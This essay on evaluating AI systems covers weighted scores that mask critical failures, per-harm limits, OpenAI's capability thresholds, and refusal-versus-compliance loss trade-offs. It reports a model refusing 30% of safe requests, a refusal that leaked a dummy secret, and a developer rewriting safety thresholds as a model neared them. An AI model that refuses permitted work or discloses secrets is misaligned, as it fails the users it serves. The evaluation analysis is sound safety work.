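Good results on minor tasks can hide a bad result on an important one, even when the use is named. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a short proof that no weighted average can prevent this. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where misreading a letter in a paragraph matters much less than reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00.

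Let q_k be a system's quality on dimension k, from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The system's score is the weighted average S = Σ_k w_k · q_k, with at least two dimensions and positive weights that sum to 1. Lonkar's "compensatory masking" proposition is that, for any dimension j regarded as critical, one possible system can score higher than another overall but be worse on j.

To prove this, suppose the first system has quality 0 on dimension j and 1 on all the others, so its score is 1 − w_j. Suppose the second system has quality b on every dimension, so its score is b. For any b between 0 and 1 − w_j, the first system scores higher, although it fails completely on the critical dimension j and the second does not.

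With twelve equally weighted hazards, for example, a system that always helps with weapons and is perfect otherwise scores 11/12, or about 0.92, which is higher than a system that scores 0.9 on every hazard. Earlier we fixed two systems and changed the weights until their order reversed. Lonkar fixes the weights and finds systems for which they give a bad result, so choosing the weights more carefully doesn't remove the problem.

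Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit for each critical error, rejecting any system that exceeds one, and using the score only to rank the rest. Credo AI also screens models before it scores them, though mostly on security, legal and technical requirements. For example, it considers DeepSeek's R1 unsuitable for many companies, however capable, because the terms of DeepSeek's own service allow training on customers' data.

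Limits take over part of the work of weights, and they can be just as decisive:

| Limit for medical advice | Limit for coding | Systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | A only |
| 10 | 15 | B only |
| 10 | 25 | both |
| 5 | 15 | neither |

Each limit concerns one kind of harm, so a doctor can help set the limit for wrong doses without having an opinion about corrupted files. But when both assistants pass, the clinic needs weights again to choose between them.

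Enforcing a low limit on the error rate takes a lot of testing. Lonkar points out that an error-free test doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If n independent trials produce no errors, the upper limit of the error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so a tester needs 2,995 error-free trials to show that the rate is below 10 per 10,000. B's medical rate of 8 per 10,000 is below that limit, but B would pass this test only about 9% of the time. Even A, with a rate of 2 per 10,000, would pass only about 55% of the time. A strict rule on a small test therefore rejects many systems that are safe enough, while a lenient rule accepts unsafe ones.

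### How OpenAI uses separate thresholds

Under its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI assesses areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats separately. A system that reaches a set level in one area gets the safeguards for that area, even if its capabilities in other areas are weak. In July 2025, for instance, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in the biological and chemical area and activated the corresponding safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

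The 2026 cybersecurity ratings were higher. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. According to OpenAI, a suitably equipped Astra can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

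These levels describe what a model can do, not how often it causes harm. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that a version of Sol for vetted security professionals completed 95% of the requests in OpenAI's own test of higher-risk security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 with its guardrails completed 1.5%. Both Sol and the specialised version are rated High. A company deciding which safeguards to build needs to know the capability, but a buyer would also want to know the completion rates.

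The developer also sets its own thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the critical cyber level. That could be a sensible response to new evidence, but a threshold constrains a company less if the company can change it when a model gets close to it.

Limits that apply to all companies would avoid this, but they require a measure that is comparable across companies. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on general capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other evaluations. Somebody still has to choose the texts, even though perplexity seems to need no list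 of tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from the company's internal code.

### Results by task, with the assumptions stated

A safety test usually contains requests that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. Reynolds argues that combining the two kinds of error into one number assumes a share of unsafe requests and a cost for each error. We can write the assumptions out as

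Loss = u · c · m + (1 − u) · o

where u is the share of requests that are unsafe, m is how often the model answers an unsafe request, and o is how often it refuses a safe one. The cost of a needless refusal is 1, and c is the cost of answering an unsafe request.

Suppose a strict model answers 2% of unsafe requests and refuses 30% of safe ones, while a permissive model answers 20% and refuses 5%. These are their losses per 100 requests:

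| Share of unsafe requests | Cost of answering one | Strict model | Permissive model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16.0 | 12.5 | permissive |
| 80% | 1 | 7.6 | 17.0 | strict |
| 1% | 1 | 29.7 | 5.2 | permissive |
| 1% | 200 | 33.7 | 45.0 | strict |

If one request in 100 is unsafe, the strict model is better only when answering an unsafe request is more than 137.5 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Most people would set the ratio much higher than that for help with a pathogen, but not for mild profanity. A tester who publishes m and o separately lets readers use their own values of u and c.

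Reynolds's pilot shows that a total score can hide large differences in performance even in a tiny test. It gave three small open models 18 items, most of them grouped into eight pairs. A model completed a pair if it did the task and followed the rules on both items. The models completed 12 pairs in 24 attempts, but all three completed the same three pairs and none completed three others. Reynolds has put one of those three failures under review because the question may have more than one defensible answer.

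In one answer in the pilot, the model refused to reveal a dummy secret but repeated it while explaining its refusal. The answer was safe by one criterion and unsafe by another, so a single pass or fail mark would leave out either the refusal or the leak.

A grader can also get a high total score while ignoring a distinction. Reynolds had language models grade the 54 answers and compared their grades with his own. The most accurate model agreed with him on task success 77.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a program that always outputs "success". Yet it never used the grade "partial success", which Reynolds had given to 11 answers. The pilot can't show which model is safer, since Reynolds wrote the items and was the only human grader, but it does show that a published total should come with a simple baseline and a breakdown by grade.

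### A range of weights

Publishers who can't defend one set of weights may still be able to defend a range. Suppose the clinic's managers agree only that medical advice should have between 70% and 90% of the weight. A then scores between 3.8 and 7.4, and B between 8.2 and 8.6. A is safer across the whole range, by 1.2 to 4.4 harms per 10,000 uses, so the managers can choose without agreeing on an exact weight. If the range started at 50%, it would include the point where A and B tie, and the publishers should report that the order depends on the weights.

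Since score ranges can overlap even when one system dominates, the publisher should also report the range of the difference between the systems' scores. The two weapons tests in the Systemic Risk Index are an example. If HarmBench has between 25% and 75% of the weight, Google's score ranges from 43 to 79 and Anthropic's from 81 to 90. Most of the other companies' ranges overlap, but the order Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Google is the same for every HarmBench weight below 75%. Readers would learn more from that 75% limit than from the equal-weight average alone.

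Somebody still has to decide what range of weights is reasonable. That is easier than choosing exact weights, but a publisher could pick a narrow range to make a ranking look firm. This is harder to hide if the publisher also reports the weight at which each pair of systems switches order, because readers can then check whether the ranking holds outside the range.

### Revising the list

A list of tasks goes out of date as systems gain abilities and people find new uses for them. Revising it on a fixed schedule is better than revising it when someone sees a need, because a designer might decide the list needs revising just when a system they favour falls behind.

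The usual way to keep old and new scores comparable is to run some systems on both lists and use the ratio of their scores as a conversion factor. This works well only if the ratio is about the same for every system. Suppose a new list adds legal advice, where A causes 15 harms per 10,000 uses and B causes 25, and weights the three tasks equally:

| Linking system | Score on old list | Score on new list | Conversion factor |
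|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 12.3 | 1.12 |
| B | 9 | 14.3 | 1.59 |

A later assistant that scores 13 on the new list would get 11.6 on the old scale if A is the link, which would make it look slightly worse than A ever was. If B is the link, it would get 8.2 and look safer than both A and B. Zhu's price index for AI had a related weakness, since dropping six of the ten benchmarks that linked older models to newer ones changed the estimated fall in prices.

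Linking through many systems and publishing the spread of the conversion factors would show how uncertain the conversion is. If the old systems are still available, retesting them on the new list is better than converting their scores. OpenAI could likewise assess Sol and Astra under both the old and rewritten versions of its framework. Otherwise, nobody will know whether later High ratings are comparable with earlier ones.

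The grading rules can change too. Reynolds proposes keeping a fixed set of prompts and answers and counting how many answers change category when the rules change. Because the answers stay the same, the models can't have caused any of these changes. He also recommends repeating or lightly rewording 10% to 20% of the items in a larger test to see how stable the results are.

Similar problems arise when two teams test systems in different ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider tests in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour and report how often they succeed. They argue that comparing two such success rates is meaningful if both rates estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them validly. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years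 on the old one. Adding patients would make each figure more precise but leave the comparison useless.

### When results extend to other tasks

Even when a tester chooses the reference tasks well, most buyers want to know about work that isn't on the list. *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, also by Reynolds, treats this as a problem of induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald examined so far fits both the claim that emeralds are green and the claim that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. We can't determine from the observations alone which claim to extend to the next emerald.

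A high score on legal questions that come with the relevant texts fits both the claim that a model reasons well about law and the claim that it answers well when someone supplies those texts. The two claims predict different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law itself, and adding more questions with supplied texts can't show which is right.

Projectibility is therefore a property of a particular inference, from these results to those cases, and not of a test. The paper describes four sources of support for such an inference:

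- a sample of the new cases themselves;
- deliberate changes to features that might matter;
- background knowledge about which differences are important;
- repetition with new systems, sites or periods.

Anyone who combines two studies in an argument must also check that both concern the same system, kind of case, conditions, outcome and period. Sellers of legal research tools skipped this kind of check when they advertised that their products were free of invented content because they drew on trusted databases. The paper cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

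The paper's main example is an invented law firm in Ontario that wants an assistant to draft research memos, which lawyers then review. The developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for the underlying model. The firm plans two uses: judging whether a clause about dismissal is enforceable, and estimating how much notice an employee should get. It tests 200 past requests of each type, once normally and once with irrelevant cases inserted among the search results. It will accept serious defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos, with 95% confidence, and no citation that leads nowhere. These are the constructed results:

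| Request and condition | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | supported |
| Dismissal clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | defeated |

The second row is unresolved because the upper limit of the defect rate is 3.11%, just above what the firm will accept.

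An average defect rate would mislead this firm whether it was high or low. Under normal conditions, 19 of the 400 reviewed memos are defective, or 4.75%, so a rule based on the average would reject the dismissal-clause memos, which are reliable enough to use. If nine tenths of the firm's requests concerned dismissal clauses, the weighted average would be only 1.35%, and the same rule would approve notice memos, 9% of which are defective.

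The firm's test also doesn't confirm the developer's score. To see whether higher scores go with fewer defects, the firm would have to try several assistants on the same requests, and it tried only one. But it can decide about dismissal clauses without knowing this, because it has direct evidence from its own work and doesn't need to infer from the benchmark.

Even a correct inference about drafts may not hold for reviewed memos. Suppose high-scoring assistants mostly omit important cases, while low-scoring ones mostly invent citations. If reviewers notice invented citations more easily than omissions, their average rate of catching defects overstates how much review helps the high-scoring assistants.

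### What an average erases

What the first tester published determines whether anyone can check such an inference later. The same paper constructs three sets of 100 test items, each item scored before and after a change in conditions. The average change is zero in all three sets. In the first, no item's score changes. In the second, 50 items improve by 0.2 and 50 get worse by 0.2. In the third, no score changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, both before and after.

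A second statistic, the average size of the changes regardless of direction, is 0.2 for the second set, which distinguishes it from the other two. Changes also cancel out in real tests. When Y. Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant context to benchmark questions in 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the average score typically changed by 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual items changed by 6.8 points on average. The comparisons share questions and related models, so they are far from independent.

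No measure of change can reveal the third set, because a serious failure that happens every time doesn't change. The paper confirms this using simulated data with known true values. For the worst tenth of items, the estimated change was close to zero (0.0013), while the estimated loss was 0.79, close to the true value of 0.80. A developer who reports only that a new version's average safety score is stable could be describing any of the three sets, and a clinic whose requests resemble those ten items would have no way to find out which.
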